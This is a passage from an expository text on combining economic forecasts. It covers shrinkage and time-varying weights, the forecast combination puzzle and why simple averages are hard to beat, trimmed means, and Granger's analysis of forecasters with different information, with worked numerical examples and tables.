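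Other evidence was mixed. Holden and Peel (1986), in *An empirical investigation of combinations of economic forecasts*, found that for British growth and inflation, a restricted combination of three econometric forecasts beat both the unrestricted combination and the plain mean. But in a simulation by Holmen (1987), the unrestricted regression did slightly better than the restricted versions. Bordley (1986), in *Linear combination of forecasts with an intercept*, defended the unrestricted regression on theoretical grounds by deriving its intercept and free weights from Bayesian principles, which combine prior beliefs with data. The intercept reflects what the decision maker believed before seeing the forecasts.

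In 1992, Aksu and Gunter compared the simple average with three kinds of least-squares weights: unrestricted, summing to one, and nonnegative. They used three macroeconomic series and 37 series from individual companies. Wang and colleagues report that combining forecasts with nonnegative weights was at least as accurate as the simple average and more accurate than using the other two kinds.

### A test with four economic models

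Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, compared many of these methods on the same data. They used forecasts of American GNP growth between 1971 and 1982, made one to four quarters ahead by four leading econometric models (Wharton, Chase, DRI and BEA). They estimated each set of weights from the previous 20 quarters and scored the methods out of sample. The table gives the MSE for nominal GNP, which includes inflation. The shrunken weights are Clemen and Winkler's own method.

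| Method | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula with correlations | 25.28 | 34.64 | 42.19 | 76.54 |
| Formula ignoring correlations | 18.37 | 31.77 | 43.10 | 50.94 |
| Free weights | 27.03 | 35.84 | 41.90 | 55.51 |
| Free weights with intercept | 30.65 | 42.54 | 42.63 | 45.04 |
| Weights shrunk towards equality | 19.24 | 31.39 | 41.33 | 53.57 |
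| Simple average | 18.17 | 31.94 | 43.76 | 47.91 |

Ignoring the correlations gave an MSE 17.4% lower than the full formula did, on average over the eight pairings of horizon and type of GNP. Free weights with an intercept were the best of these methods at four quarters ahead but the worst at one and two. The scoring covered only about 25 quarters, so small differences in the table mean little.

The full formula did so badly because the error correlations ranged from 0.82 to 0.96, which makes the weights extremely sensitive to small changes in the estimates. In one of Clemen and Winkler's extreme examples, from a version that used only five past quarters, the models forecast growth of 8.5%, 7.4%, 3.3% and 7.6%. The formula gave Wharton a weight of −2.36 and DRI a weight of 3.36, and the combined forecast was that GNP would shrink at an annual rate of 9%. It grew by 6.8%, and a simple average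 would have forecast 6.7%.

Limiting the combined forecast to the range of the individual ones prevents such large errors, but it reduced the MSE by only 6.9% on average. Counting recent errors more heavily helped slightly at best. When each quarter counted 1.8 times as much as the one before, the mean absolute error rose by 23.4%. Discounting older errors this heavily leaves the formula with even less data.

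### Shrinking the weights towards equality

Clemen and Winkler's shrinkage method mixes the estimated matrix with a prior one, meaning one that the forecaster chooses before looking at the errors. In the prior matrix, Σ₀, every forecast has the same variance and every pair has the same correlation, which they set at 0.7. If Σ̂ is the matrix estimated from n past errors, the method uses

Σ*⁻¹ = (a × Σ₀⁻¹ + n × Σ̂⁻¹) / (a + n)

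in the usual formula for the weights. The number a is how many observations the prior is worth. If a is 0, the weights are the ordinary estimated ones, and as a grows, they approach equality. The table above uses a = 20, so the prior and the data count equally. Higher values gave slightly better results overall, though at three quarters ahead a value of 4 was the best for nominal GNP.

Diebold and Pauly applied the idea to the weights themselves. In its simplest form,

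shrunken weight = λ × estimated weight + (1 − λ) / N,

where λ lies between 0 and 1. They suggested ways of choosing λ from the data. Halving the distance to equality in the example from the previous section, where the estimated weights were 1.24 and −0.24, gives 0.87 and 0.13. If the forecaster had overestimated the correlation as 0.8 when it was really 0.5, this reduces the variance from 4.86 to 3.86, almost the best possible. If 0.8 was right, the variance rises from 3.81 to 4.27. Shrinkage therefore works like insurance, and it costs something when the estimate was accurate.

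Another way to steady the estimates is to assume that the covariances follow a simple pattern. In 1983 Figlewski combined inflation forecasts from a survey of economists using a single-index model, which restricts the covariances much as a standard model of the stock market does. His combination improved substantially on the simple average, so correlations can be useful if the forecaster doesn't have to estimate each one separately.

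Clemen and Winkler also suggested treating forecasters as interchangeable only within groups, such as econometric models or human experts. In the three-forecast example, this would mean averaging the two near-duplicates first.

### Weights that change over time

The best weights may change, for instance because one of the forecasters improves. In 1987 Diebold and Pauly proposed several regressions that allow for this. One makes the weight a function of time, such as

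wₜ = a + b × t,

and estimates a and b in place of a single weight. Another lets the weights vary randomly. Later work often assumes that each weight equals its previous value plus a random change, wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + uₜ, and updates the estimate after every outcome.

In Diebold and Pauly's numerical examples, where the quality of the forecasts changed over time, changing the weights helped substantially. But a weight can't follow a straight line indefinitely. If it starts at 0.7 and falls by 0.02 a month, it becomes negative after three years. Changes are also harder to detect in real data than in simulations. In 1984, Engle, Granger and Kraft combined two inflation forecasts with changing weights and did no better than with fixed weights.

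### Bunn's probability of outperformance

Bunn proposed a method in 1975 that needs no variances or covariances. The weight on a forecast is the probability that it will be closer to the outcome than its rivals. The forecaster starts with a judgment and updates it by counting. For two forecasts,

weight on A = (a + number of times A was closer) / (a + b + number of comparisons),

where a and b express the starting belief. A forecaster who begins with a = b = 2 and then sees A win seven comparisons out of ten gives A a weight of 9/14 = 0.64. The weights always lie between 0 and 1, and one enormous error counts as a single loss. By the same token, a forecaster who is usually slightly closer but sometimes disastrously wrong gets too much weight.

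In Bunn's 1977 simulations, his method did better than the minimum-variance formula with fewer than 10 past observations, and possibly with up to 30. Simon French objected in 1980, and he and Bunn argued over whether the weights should instead be the probabilities that each model is the true one. In Bunn's simulations, those probabilities performed poorly when the forecasts were nearly equally good. Gupta and Wilton later extended Bunn's method by asking for the odds that each forecast would beat each of the others. When they applied it to Clemen and Winkler's GNP forecasts, it beat the individual models and was especially useful with little data.

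### Software and later methods

Wang and colleagues reported in 2022 that ForecastComb, a package for the statistical language R, included several of the older methods, among them the matrix formula, Granger and Ramanathan's three regressions and weights based on ranks. The package also has a regression that minimises absolute errors, which makes it less sensitive to outliers.

Much of the research concerns cases with many forecasts and a short record. With ten forecasts and eight past outcomes, some set of weights would usually have made every past combined forecast exactly right, but this is no evidence that the next one will be accurate. To deal with this problem, Aiolfi and Timmermann (2006) sort the forecasts into clusters with similar past performance, average within each cluster and estimate weights only for the clusters. Diebold and Shin (2019) start with the LASSO, a form of regression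 that sets some weights to exactly zero, and then shrink the remaining weights towards equality.

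## Why a simple average is hard to beat

By the late 1980s, forecasters had many ways of estimating weights but little evidence that any of them reliably beat the simple average. Clemen ended his 1989 review by asking why the simple average works so well and when other methods work better. Later researchers have attributed most of its success to errors in estimating weights. These errors make the combined forecast less accurate, and even the ideal weights are usually only slightly more accurate than a simple average.

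### The record

Clemen reported that in many of the studies he had read, the simple average "has performed best or almost best". He described his review as a catalogue and left critical assessment to others, so this is an impression from wide reading more than a measurement.

In 2001, Armstrong collected 30 comparisons between an equally weighted combination and its component forecasts, using only forecasts made before the outcomes were known. Each combination included between two and 79 forecasts, on subjects including housing starts, hog prices and the survival of patients in intensive care. On average, the combinations' errors were 12.5% smaller than the typical error of their components, with reductions ranging from 3% to 24%.

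All 30 comparisons showed a gain, but averaging nearly guarantees one, so only the size of the gain is informative. The 12.5% average gain also mixes different measures of error, although cutting every error by 10% cuts the squared errors by 19%, and it gives a study of six forecasts as much influence as one of 6,560. Most importantly, the comparisons are between the simple average and single forecasts, not combinations that use estimated weights, so they support combining forecasts but provide little evidence about how to do it.

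One of the 30 studies, by Batchelor and Dua (1995), provides a test of the formula for equally correlated forecasts. It covered forecasts of four American economic variables by 22 economists. Averaging the forecasts of any two economists reduced the MSE by 9.2%, and averaging those of ten reduced it by 16.4%. Under the formula, averaging N forecasts whose errors have a correlation of r reduces the MSE by (1 − r) × (1 − 1/N). The reduction for two economists implies a correlation of 0.816, which gives a predicted reduction of 16.6% for ten, close to the observed figure.

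Stock and Watson (2004) named the forecast combination puzzle in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*. They used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Each component forecast used past output growth and one predictor. These forecasts were unstable across time and countries, and on average they did worse than a benchmark that used past growth alone, but combinations of them often beat the benchmark. The most successful combinations, such as the mean, responded least to each component's recent performance.

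In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) ran a similar contest using the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. They compared the simple average with trimmed means, weights based on past performance, least-squares weights, Bayesian shrinkage and principal components, which summarise many forecasts by a few common movements. Only a few of these methods beat the simple average out of sample for GDP growth and unemployment. The evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation, but Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) report in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that these gains became doubtful once the data included a period of financial crisis. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes Genre and colleagues' conclusion that there was "only a very modest case" for anything other than equal weights.

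The American Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968, allows a much larger test. Elliott took all 9,015 groups of three forecasters who had forecast real GDP in at least 15 of the same quarters since 1980. He estimated the optimal weights on the first two thirds of each group's record and tested them on the rest. The simple average did better in 64% of the groups. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts - On Why Averaging Beats Optimal Linear Weights*, repeated the test on the 6,648 groups with more than 40 quarters in common, and the average did better in only about half of them. The same forecasters appear in many groups, so the tests are far from independent. Still, if the optimal weights do worse because they are hard to estimate, the average's advantage should shrink with longer records, as it did here.

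### What it costs to estimate a weight

Suppose that two unbiased forecasts have error variances of 4 and 5 and an error covariance of 2.5. Bates and Granger's formula gives the better forecast a weight of (5 − 2.5)/(4 + 5 − 5) = 0.625, and the combined forecast has an error variance of 3.4375. The simple average has an error variance of (4 + 5 + 5)/4 = 3.5, which is 0.0625, or a little under 2%, higher.

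The forecaster doesn't know that the best weight is 0.625, and has to estimate it from T past errors. The sum-to-one regression does this by fitting

e₂ = w × (e₂ − e₁) + error.

The error in this regression is the error of the combined forecast, so its variance is 3.4375. The variance of e₂ − e₁ is 4 + 5 − 5 = 4. In a regression with one coefficient, the variance of the estimated coefficient is approximately the error variance divided by T times the variance of the explanatory variable, which here is 3.4375/(4T). A weight that is off by d raises the variance of the combination by 4d². The average cost of estimation is therefore

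4 × 3.4375/(4T) = 3.4375/T.

Estimated weights do as well as the simple average when 3.4375/T equals 0.0625, so T = 55. That is more than four and a half years of monthly forecasts or almost 14 years of quarterly ones.

| Past errors | Typical error in the estimated weight | Variance with the estimated weight | Variance of the simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 3.78 | 3.50 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
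| 55 | 0.125 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 3.47 | 3.50 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 3.45 | 3.50 |

The simple average also uses the wrong weight, 0.5 instead of 0.625, an error of 0.125. It is still more accurate as long as the estimated weight is typically off by more than that. Once there are 200 past errors to estimate from, the estimated weight does better, but only by 1.3%.

Estimating weights adds to the combined forecast's error variance, and it adds more when there are more forecasts. With m forecasts there are m − 1 weights to estimate, since the last follows from the others, and each adds about the same amount. Elliott and Liao put the total increase at (m − 1)/T times the best possible variance, where T is the number of past errors for each forecast. For Clemen and Winkler's four GNP models and 20 past quarters, this comes to 15%. With ten forecasts, it takes 450 past errors, or more than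 112 years of quarterly data, to bring the increase down to 2%. These figures assume that the error variances and correlations never change, which is the best case for estimated weights.

Simulations closely match this rule. In one by Elliott, equal weights were the best for four forecasts, and he estimated the weights from 40 past errors. The rule predicts that estimating the weights raises the MSE by 3/40, or 7.5%. The simple average should therefore have an MSE 7% lower than the estimated weights, and it did.

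Smith and Wallis made estimation error the leading explanation of the puzzle in a 2009 paper. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues summarise its conclusions in *The forecast combination puzzle* (2016). Smith and Wallis expected a simple average to be more accurate than a combination with estimated weights, and advised forecasters who do estimate weights to ignore the covariances, as Newbold and Granger had in 1974. They also reexamined an example from Stock and Watson's work and concluded that the puzzle there "rests on a gain in MSFE that has no practical significance", meaning that the average's advantage in mean squared forecast error was too small to matter.

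Their algebra mainly concerned the case where equal weights are ideal, as Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) point out in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. In that case, estimating the weights can only add noise. The example above shows that the argument also holds when the best weights are unequal, provided they aren't too unequal for the length of the record.

Claeskens and colleagues objected that the usual derivation finds the best weights as if they were fixed numbers and only then replaces them with estimates. They treated the weight as random from the start. If the weight is independent of the forecasts, the variance of the combination rises by the variance of the weight times the variance of the gap between the forecasts, the same increase as in the calculation above. They also found that a random weight can make a combination of two unbiased forecasts biased. Suppose that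 museum forecaster A is as often 4 visitors above B as 4 below, and that A's weight is 0.7 on the high days and 0.3 on the low ones. The combination is then 2.8 above B on the high days and 1.2 below on the low days, so it is 0.8 too high on average.

In their simulations this bias was negligible. They generated series in which each value depended on the previous two, with coefficients φ₁ and φ₂, plus a random shock with variance 1. One forecast used only the latest value and the other only the value before it. They estimated the weight from about 30 observations and repeated this a million times. The table gives the error variance of the combined forecasts for four of their settings.

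| φ₁ and φ₂ | Average estimated weight on forecast 1 | Simple average | Estimated weight | Estimated weight, ignoring the covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.54 | 1.032 | 1.067 | 1.034 |
| 0.5 and −0.3 | 0.73 | 1.125 | 1.137 | 1.120 |
| 0.5 and −0.1 | 0.95 | 1.077 | 1.049 | 1.068 |
| 0.5 and −0.9 | 0.19 | 2.706 | 2.284 | 2.320 |

When both coefficients are 0.4, the forecasts are about equally accurate, and estimating the weight raises the variance by 3.5%, close to the 1/30 that the rule predicts. The simple average also does slightly better than the full formula when the estimated weight averages 0.73. When the forecasts differ greatly in quality, estimating the weight does better, by as much as 16%. Ignoring the covariance is never the worst choice in these four cases, which supports the old advice to ignore it.

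### How little there is to gain

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the ideal weights would give a forecast little more accurate than the simple average. Elliott asked how large the gain in accuracy could be, assuming that all the forecasts have the same error variance, no two errors are negatively correlated and no ideal weight is negative.

With three forecasts, the error variance of the simple average is at most 11% higher than that of the ideal weights. The gap is this large when the errors of two forecasts are uncorrelated with each other and each has a correlation of 0.5 with the errors of the third. The ideal weights then average the first two forecasts and ignore the third. With four forecasts, the simple average can be at most 25% worse. But uncorrelated errors are very rare. Among the 1,229 pairs of American forecasters that Elliott examined, one had a negative correlation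 and few had one below 0.4. If the errors of the two useful forecasts have a correlation of 0.4, the simple average of all three is less than 5% worse than the ideal weights.

Elliott and Liao then drew random sets of correlations that met the same conditions, for groups of four to eight forecasts. In the vast majority of these sets, the simple average was less than 5% worse than the best weights. With four forecasts, a gain of 5% is worth pursuing only if there are more than 60 past errors. With seven forecasts and 100 past errors, nearly all of the possible gains were smaller than the loss from estimating the weights. With 200 past errors, 90% still were.

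The case for a simple average depends largely on the assumption of equal variances. Elliott found that it roughly holds in the American survey, and he suggested that poor forecasters tend to stop taking part. Armstrong cites other evidence that supports the assumption. When MacLaughlin ranked 12 American econometric services by accuracy, their rankings for 1971 and 1972 were negatively related. Pencavel compared five models of the British economy between 1962 and 1967 and found that the best in one year did not tend to be the best in the next. If past accuracy doesn't predict future accuracy, weights based on it mostly reflect chance.

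Qian and colleagues argue that researchers usually screen their forecasts before combining them, so some of the simple average's success is due to the screening. They add that researchers have less reason to mention the simple average when it does badly, which could make the published record too favourable to it.

### When the world shifts

Hendry and Clements (2002), in *Pooling of Forecasts*, offered an explanation that doesn't depend on estimation error. They assumed that every model is wrong in a different way and that the variables in the models sometimes jump to a new level. Weights estimated before a jump favour the models that were forecasting well. If one of those models misses the jump, a combination that gives it extra weight loses more accuracy than a simple average does.

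In their simulations, the outcome was the sum of two variables, here called X and Z, plus noise. X and Z had a correlation of 0.75, and X varied more. One model used only X and the other only Z, and there were 20 past observations. The table gives the MSE of the next forecast if Z jumps just before that forecast.

| Jump in Z | Model with X only | Model with Z only | Simple average | Estimated weights | Estimated weights, ignoring the covariance |
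|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 1.20 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| One standard deviation | 1.64 | 2.52 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Two standard deviations | 4.64 | 6.50 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

The model with X leaves out Z, so it misses the jump and its forecast is too low. The model with Z forecasts too high when Z jumps alone, because Z usually rose together with X in the past and the coefficient on Z therefore includes part of X's effect. The two errors are about the same size, so equal weights cancel them almost exactly. The estimated weights cancel less of the error because they are larger for the model with X, which had been more accurate.

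Without a jump, the estimated weights were slightly better than the simple average even with only 20 observations, so estimation error can't explain why they did worse in the other two rows. Jumps make estimated weights riskier, but whether the weights do worse than the simple average depends on where the jump happens. When Hendry and Clements made Z the more variable of the two and then let it jump by one standard deviation, the estimated weights still did better, with an MSE of 0.32 against 0.44 for the simple average.

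Hendry and Clements also suspected that estimation "probably does not explain much of the success of pooling". They argued that combining often beats single forecasts whether or not anyone estimates the weights. This is compatible with Smith and Wallis, who asked why one way of combining beats another. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice, because a forecaster who worries about jumps will drop old data, and a shorter record makes the estimated weights noisier.

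### Why tests rarely settle the matter

Frazier and colleagues argue that part of the puzzle comes from how researchers test for it. A typical study tests whether estimated weights are significantly better than equal weights, and favors equal weights if it finds no significant difference. But these tests are not good at finding differences.

To check, they used the same kind of series as Smith and Wallis, with half of the data for estimation and half for evaluation. In one setting the best weight was 0.25, so the test should have rejected the simple average, but it did so less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000. They found similar results for forecasts of whole probability distributions, which Smith and Wallis had not considered.

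The example with error variances of 4 and 5 shows why this happens. Suppose the forecaster knows the best weight, 0.625, and wants to show that it beats 0.5. The difference in squared error averages 0.0625, but its standard deviation across forecasts is about 0.93 if the errors are normally distributed. For an even chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the forecaster needs about 850 outcomes, or 71 years of monthly forecasts.

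Weak tests explain why so many studies fail to show that estimated weights are better, but not why some studies find them clearly worse. In Clemen and Winkler's test, the full formula had an MSE 39% higher than the simple average for nominal GNP one quarter ahead. Estimation error explains that gap much more easily than a weak test does.

Frazier and colleagues propose estimating the models and the weights together in a single step, instead of the usual practice of fitting each model separately and then looking for weights. They report that single-step combinations avoid the puzzle except in trivial cases, and that it disappeared with daily returns on the S&P 500 share index. But this method requires control of the models, so it can't help a central bank that receives a number from each of 50 forecasters.

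### Trimmed means and medians

One absurd forecast can ruin a simple average. Suppose five people forecast the museum's visitors as 95, 98, 100, 103 and 154, where the last is a typing error for 104. The mean is 110, while the median, or middle forecast, is 100. A trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest, which gives 100.3. A winsorized mean replaces the highest and lowest with their nearest neighbours and averages the resulting 98, 98, 100, 103 and 103, which gives 100.4. None of these methods needs a record of past errors.

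Researchers disagree about whether they are better than the mean. Armstrong describes three comparisons:

- Agnew (1985) used forecasts of six American variables by 16 economists for the years 1977 to 1982. The median's mean absolute error was about 4.8% lower than the mean's.
- McNees (1992) used 22 experts and seven variables and found little difference. The mean was better on squared errors and the median on absolute errors.
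- Larreche and Moinpour (1983) asked groups of five business students to forecast market shares in a simulation. The median was closer in 56% of 96 comparisons, which would happen by luck about one time in eight if the two were equally good.

Wang and colleagues report that Stock and Watson's results favoured the mean. They also report that Jose and Winkler compared all four methods in 2008 and found trimmed and winsorized means appealing, particularly when the forecasts were far apart. Armstrong recommends trimming whenever there are at least five forecasts, but he calls this advice speculative. The main argument for trimming is that it protects against blunders. It can't help when all the forecasters make the same mistake, and it discards some information when none of them has blundered.

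### Where unequal weights win

The example above needed 55 past errors because the two forecasts were nearly equally good. With error variances of 4 and 9 and a correlation of 0.5, the simple average has a variance 23% higher than the best weights do, and fewer than ten past errors are enough for estimated weights to beat it. Bates and Granger's 1969 paper contains a case of this kind, which Hendry and Clements recalculated. It uses a straight-line trend and an exponential trend to forecast the output of the British gas, electricity and water industries from 1950 to 1965. The squared errors add up to 263 for the straight line, 84 for the exponential and 110 for a simple average of the two, so the average is worse than the exponential trend alone. Giving the straight line a weight of 0.16 reduces the total to 79. Nobody could have known that weight in advance, but Bates and Granger did better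 still with weights that changed over time.

Unequal weights have also succeeded on larger sets of data. Armstrong reports that Lobo (1991) compared four sets of regression weights with equal weights on forecasts of quarterly company earnings. All four did better, with an average error of 52.8% against 56% for equal weights. Shamseldin, O'Connor and Liang (1997) forecast how much rainfall would run off into rivers in 11 regions. Equal weights reduced the error of the typical forecast by 9.4%, and two methods based on past accuracy reduced it by 14.6% on average. Armstrong advises starting with equal weights and departing from them only on strong evidence, and then perhaps moving only halfway toward the new weights.

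Qian and colleagues object to treating the simple average as a safe default. Sometimes no combination can do much better than the best single forecast, and the sensible aim is to match that forecast. Suppose one forecaster has the right model and the other always forecasts the historical mean. If the predictable and unpredictable parts of the outcome have equal variance, the simple average has an MSE 25% higher than the right model alone, however much data there is. In other cases each forecast contains information the others lack, and a combination can beat all of them.

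Finding the best combination of forecasts takes more data than matching the best single forecast. Results by Yang (2004), which Qian and colleagues build on, give the approximate smallest extra error that any method can guarantee in the worst case for each aim. With ten forecasts and 200 outcomes, this error is about 13 times larger for finding the best combination, leaving aside constants in the formulas. Qian and colleagues therefore propose a method that treats the simple average as another candidate, alongside the individual forecasts and combinations that try to beat the best forecast, and shifts weight towards whichever has been doing best.

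*Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses* (2025) argues that equal weights may not suit financial analysts' earnings forecasts, because analysts differ in expertise. It notes that when forecast errors are uncorrelated and have unequal variances, the best weights are also unequal. This result has been known since 1969, and it does not account for the error introduced by estimating the variances.

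*From Many Models, One* (2025) addresses this problem more directly. Its method updates the weights of many macroeconomic models after each outcome, based only on the size of their past losses, so it needs no assumptions about bias or covariances. A mathematical guarantee limits how far the combination can fall behind the best single model. But a simple average often beats the best single model, so the guarantee doesn't by itself show that the method is better than the average.

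*The Simulacrum* (2026) tries to avoid relying on one short record to estimate the weights by first training a neural network on many simulated series. Each is a weighted mixture of two standard forecasting models, exponential smoothing and ARIMA (the Box–Jenkins family), with a weight drawn at random between 0 and 1. Because the true weight is known, the network can learn to estimate it from the series, and it can then be applied to real series. How well this works must depend on how closely real series resemble such mixtures.

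Survey forecasters are also hard to weight because they come and go. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) notes that institutions usually average whatever forecasts have arrived, while most methods for estimating weights assume a fixed group. A forecaster who has answered in only six of the last 20 quarters has little record on which to base a weight.

Elliott and Liao propose a method close to the simple average. It calculates the past MSE of the plain average of every possible subset of the forecasts and uses the subset with the lowest. Because the weights within a subset are always equal, the data are needed only to choose which forecasts to leave out. In simulations with eight forecasts and 100 past errors, when averaging two of the eight was ideal, choosing a subset gave an MSE of 1.53, compared with 1.61 for estimated weights and 1.74 for the simple average of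 all eight. When averaging seven of the eight was ideal, the simple average had the lowest MSE, 1.16, and choosing a subset gave 1.21.

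## Granger's 1989 review: forecasters with different information

Most of the methods described so far take the forecasts as given and look for good weights. In 1989 Granger asked what the forecasters knew when they made their forecasts. His review appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of Forecasting* marking twenty years since his paper with Bates. Wallis recounts that Granger declined to survey the literature, which he called "voluminous and rather repetitive", and used his seven pages to propose new work. His main theme was the information set, meaning everything a forecaster knows and uses.

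### Using the same information badly

Granger returned to the 1969 set-up, in which combining can help only if neither forecast makes the best use of the information they share. Bates and Granger's two trends for the output of the British utilities fit this set-up because both use only past output. The exponential trend was too high on average, and much of the gain from combining came from correcting this bias. Clements reports that adding the exponential trend's average past error to each new forecast lowers its sum of squared errors to 77, compared with 79 when it is combined with the straight line. Once both trends are corrected this way, no combination with a weight between 0 and 1 on the straight line improves on the exponential trend alone.

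Granger thought that forecasters more often have different information, and that each may use their own information as well as possible. Combining their forecasts can then help even though nobody has made a mistake.

### Why averaging forecasts wastes information

In Granger's model, all N forecasters share some public information, and each also has private information that nobody else has. The pieces are unrelated to one another, and each raises or lowers the best forecast.

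Suppose three forecasters all know the weather and the school calendar, which point to 100 visitors at the museum. Forecaster A has also heard that a coach party is coming, which should add 12 visitors. B knows that a nearby road will be closed, which should reduce the number by 6. C knows about a television feature, which should add 9. They forecast 112, 94 and 109, and each forecast is the best possible given what that forecaster knows. The average is 105. Anyone who knew all three pieces of news would forecast 100 + 12 − 6 + 9 = 115, which is higher than any of the three forecasts.

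The average counts the public information in full but only a third of each private piece:

average = public forecast + (sum of the private parts)/N.

The best forecast counts everything in full:

best forecast = public forecast + sum of the private parts.

Adding up the forecasts, without dividing by N, gives the private parts their full size but counts the public forecast N times. Subtracting it N − 1 times corrects this. If f₀ is the forecast that somebody with only the public information would make,

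best forecast = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) − (N − 1) × f₀.

For the museum, this is 315 − 2 × 100 = 115. Granger wrote that "aggregating forecasts is not the same as aggregating information sets". Unequal weights on A, B and C wouldn't have solved the problem if they still added up to one, because each private part needs a weight of one.

Adding forecasters doesn't help in this model. Clements points out that as N grows, the average approaches the public forecast, because each forecaster's private information gets a weight of only 1/N. If ten forecasters each have an equally important piece of private information, their forecasts together contain all of it, but averaging them reduces the MSE by just 10%, not counting the error from what nobody could have known.

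### Ten forecasters with noisy signals

Wallis calculated how much accuracy the average loses, which Granger hadn't done. Wallis used a slightly different set-up, in which every signal is an estimate of the outcome itself. Each forecaster sees a public signal and a private one. The signals have independent errors, and each forecaster weights the two optimally.

If every signal has an error variance of 1, each forecaster gives the two signals equal weight and has an MSE of 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. In the average of ten forecasts, the public signal still has a weight of one half and each private signal has a weight of one twentieth, so the MSE is 1/4 + 10/400 = 0.275. Somebody who saw all eleven signals would weight them equally and have an MSE of 1/11, or about 0.09.

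The average gives the public signal a weight of 1/2 and each private signal 1/20, whereas the best forecast gives every signal 1/11. Multiplying the average by 20/11 raises each private signal's weight to 1/11 but also raises the public signal's to 10/11, so the forecaster subtracts 9/11 of the public forecast. The weights are therefore 1.82 on the average and −0.82 on the public forecast.

| Forecasters | MSE of one forecaster | MSE of the simple average | MSE with all signals pooled | Weight on the average | Weight on the public forecast |
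|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.333 | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.167 | 1.67 | −0.67 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.091 | 1.82 | −0.82 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.253 | 0.010 | 1.98 | −0.98 |

The ten forecasters are equally accurate, and every pair of them has an error correlation of 0.5, so equal weights are the best weights that add up to one. Better estimates of the variances and correlations could not do better. The improvement comes from adding an eleventh forecast, the public one, which is much worse than the others (its MSE is 1). The 1969 formula gives the same weights if the average is forecast 1 and the public forecast is forecast 2. Their error variances are 0.275 and 1 and their covariance is 0.5, so the weight on the average is (1 − 0.5)/(0.275 + 1 − 1) = 1.82.

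Real gains are likely to be much smaller than those in the table, because outcomes also depend on events that none of the forecasters can foresee. If such events add 1 to the variance of every error, the average has an MSE of 1.275 and the best forecast 1.09, so the correction reduces the MSE by 14% rather than 67%.

### Analysts and growth forecasts

Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001) reached the same result without citing Granger. In *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast*, they showed mathematically that the mean of financial analysts' forecasts of a company's earnings gives too much weight to what all the analysts know and too little to what each knows alone.

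They had no formula like Granger's for the correction, because nobody can see an analyst's public and private information separately. Instead, they used revisions to the mean forecast. When analysts receive new private information, the mean moves in the right direction but not far enough, so a better forecast is the current mean plus some positive multiple of its latest change. If the multiple is 0.5 and the mean has risen from $2.00 to $2.10 a share, the corrected forecast is $2.15.

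In *Consensus Forecasts and Inefficient Information Aggregation*, Crowe (2010) applied a similar adjustment to forecasts of economic growth, which Consensus Economics collects every month for the current year and the next. Crowe estimated the adjustment for 38 countries on data from 1989 to 2006 and tested it on the current-year forecasts for 2007 and 2008. It reduced the root mean square error by about 5%, or the MSE by nearly 10%. Two years is a short test, and 2008 may have favoured the method, since following the direction of revisions works well when forecasters keep lowering their forecasts in a crisis. Crowe found similar results with forecasts of American nominal GDP.

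Granger also found that individual forecasters weren't being irrational. The errors of a mean forecast can be predictable even if no individual forecaster's errors are, so economists who test whether forecasters use their information properly can't treat a pattern in the errors of the mean as evidence that the forecasters are making mistakes.

Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, argues that the average gives shared information its proper weight and private information too little, and disputes the explanation that it counts public information too heavily. His account is true of Granger's model, where the average counts the 100 visitors in full. In Wallis's version the weights on the signals have to add up to one, so too little weight on the private signals means too much on the public one. In both models, the remedy is to move the average away from the public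 forecast.

Satopää also extended the result to other kinds of average. If forecasters use their information accurately, any combination that always lies strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts wastes some of what they know. This applies to medians and trimmed means as well as weighted averages. His proof requires only that each forecaster has a finite amount of information.

Averages can still do well, as in the previous section, because forecasters disagree for more than one reason. Galton's guessers all looked at the same ox, so their guesses differed mainly because they misjudged it in different ways. Averaging is a good way to remove such mistakes, but it tends to lose real differences in knowledge. Most panels probably have some of both, and we can't tell how much from the single number that each person reports.

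### When nobody knows the public forecast

Granger's correction is very sensitive to the public forecast, which someone usually has to guess. If the museum's manager guesses 101 when it is really 100, the corrected forecast falls by 2 with three forecasters and by 49 with 50 forecasters.

Some information is also neither public nor private, because several forecasters have it but not all. If both A and B had heard about the coach party, B would have forecast 106, and the formula would give 112 + 106 + 109 − 200 = 127. The right answer would still be 115, but the formula counts the coach party twice.

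Satopää shows how a forecaster can combine forecasts without a public forecast. Suppose that a museum usually has 100 visitors and that two forecasters share one piece of news and each have another of their own, all equally important. The best combination adds to 100 two thirds of each forecaster's departure from it, whereas a simple average adds half. This gives the shared news too much weight, 4/3 instead of 1, but raises the weight on each private piece from 1/2 to 2/3. The MSE exceeds that of pooling the news by 1/3 of the variance of one piece of news, down from 1/2 with the simple average. Granger and Ramanathan's regression with an intercept and free weights can estimate weights like these if there are enough past forecasts.

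Another approach is to ask forecasters to report the public information along with their own predictions. Chen, Fine and Huberman (2002) tested this on laboratory groups in *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions*. Predictions corrected with these reports did well compared with a market in which people traded on the outcome. Using the true public information would have worked better still, but it is not available outside the laboratory.

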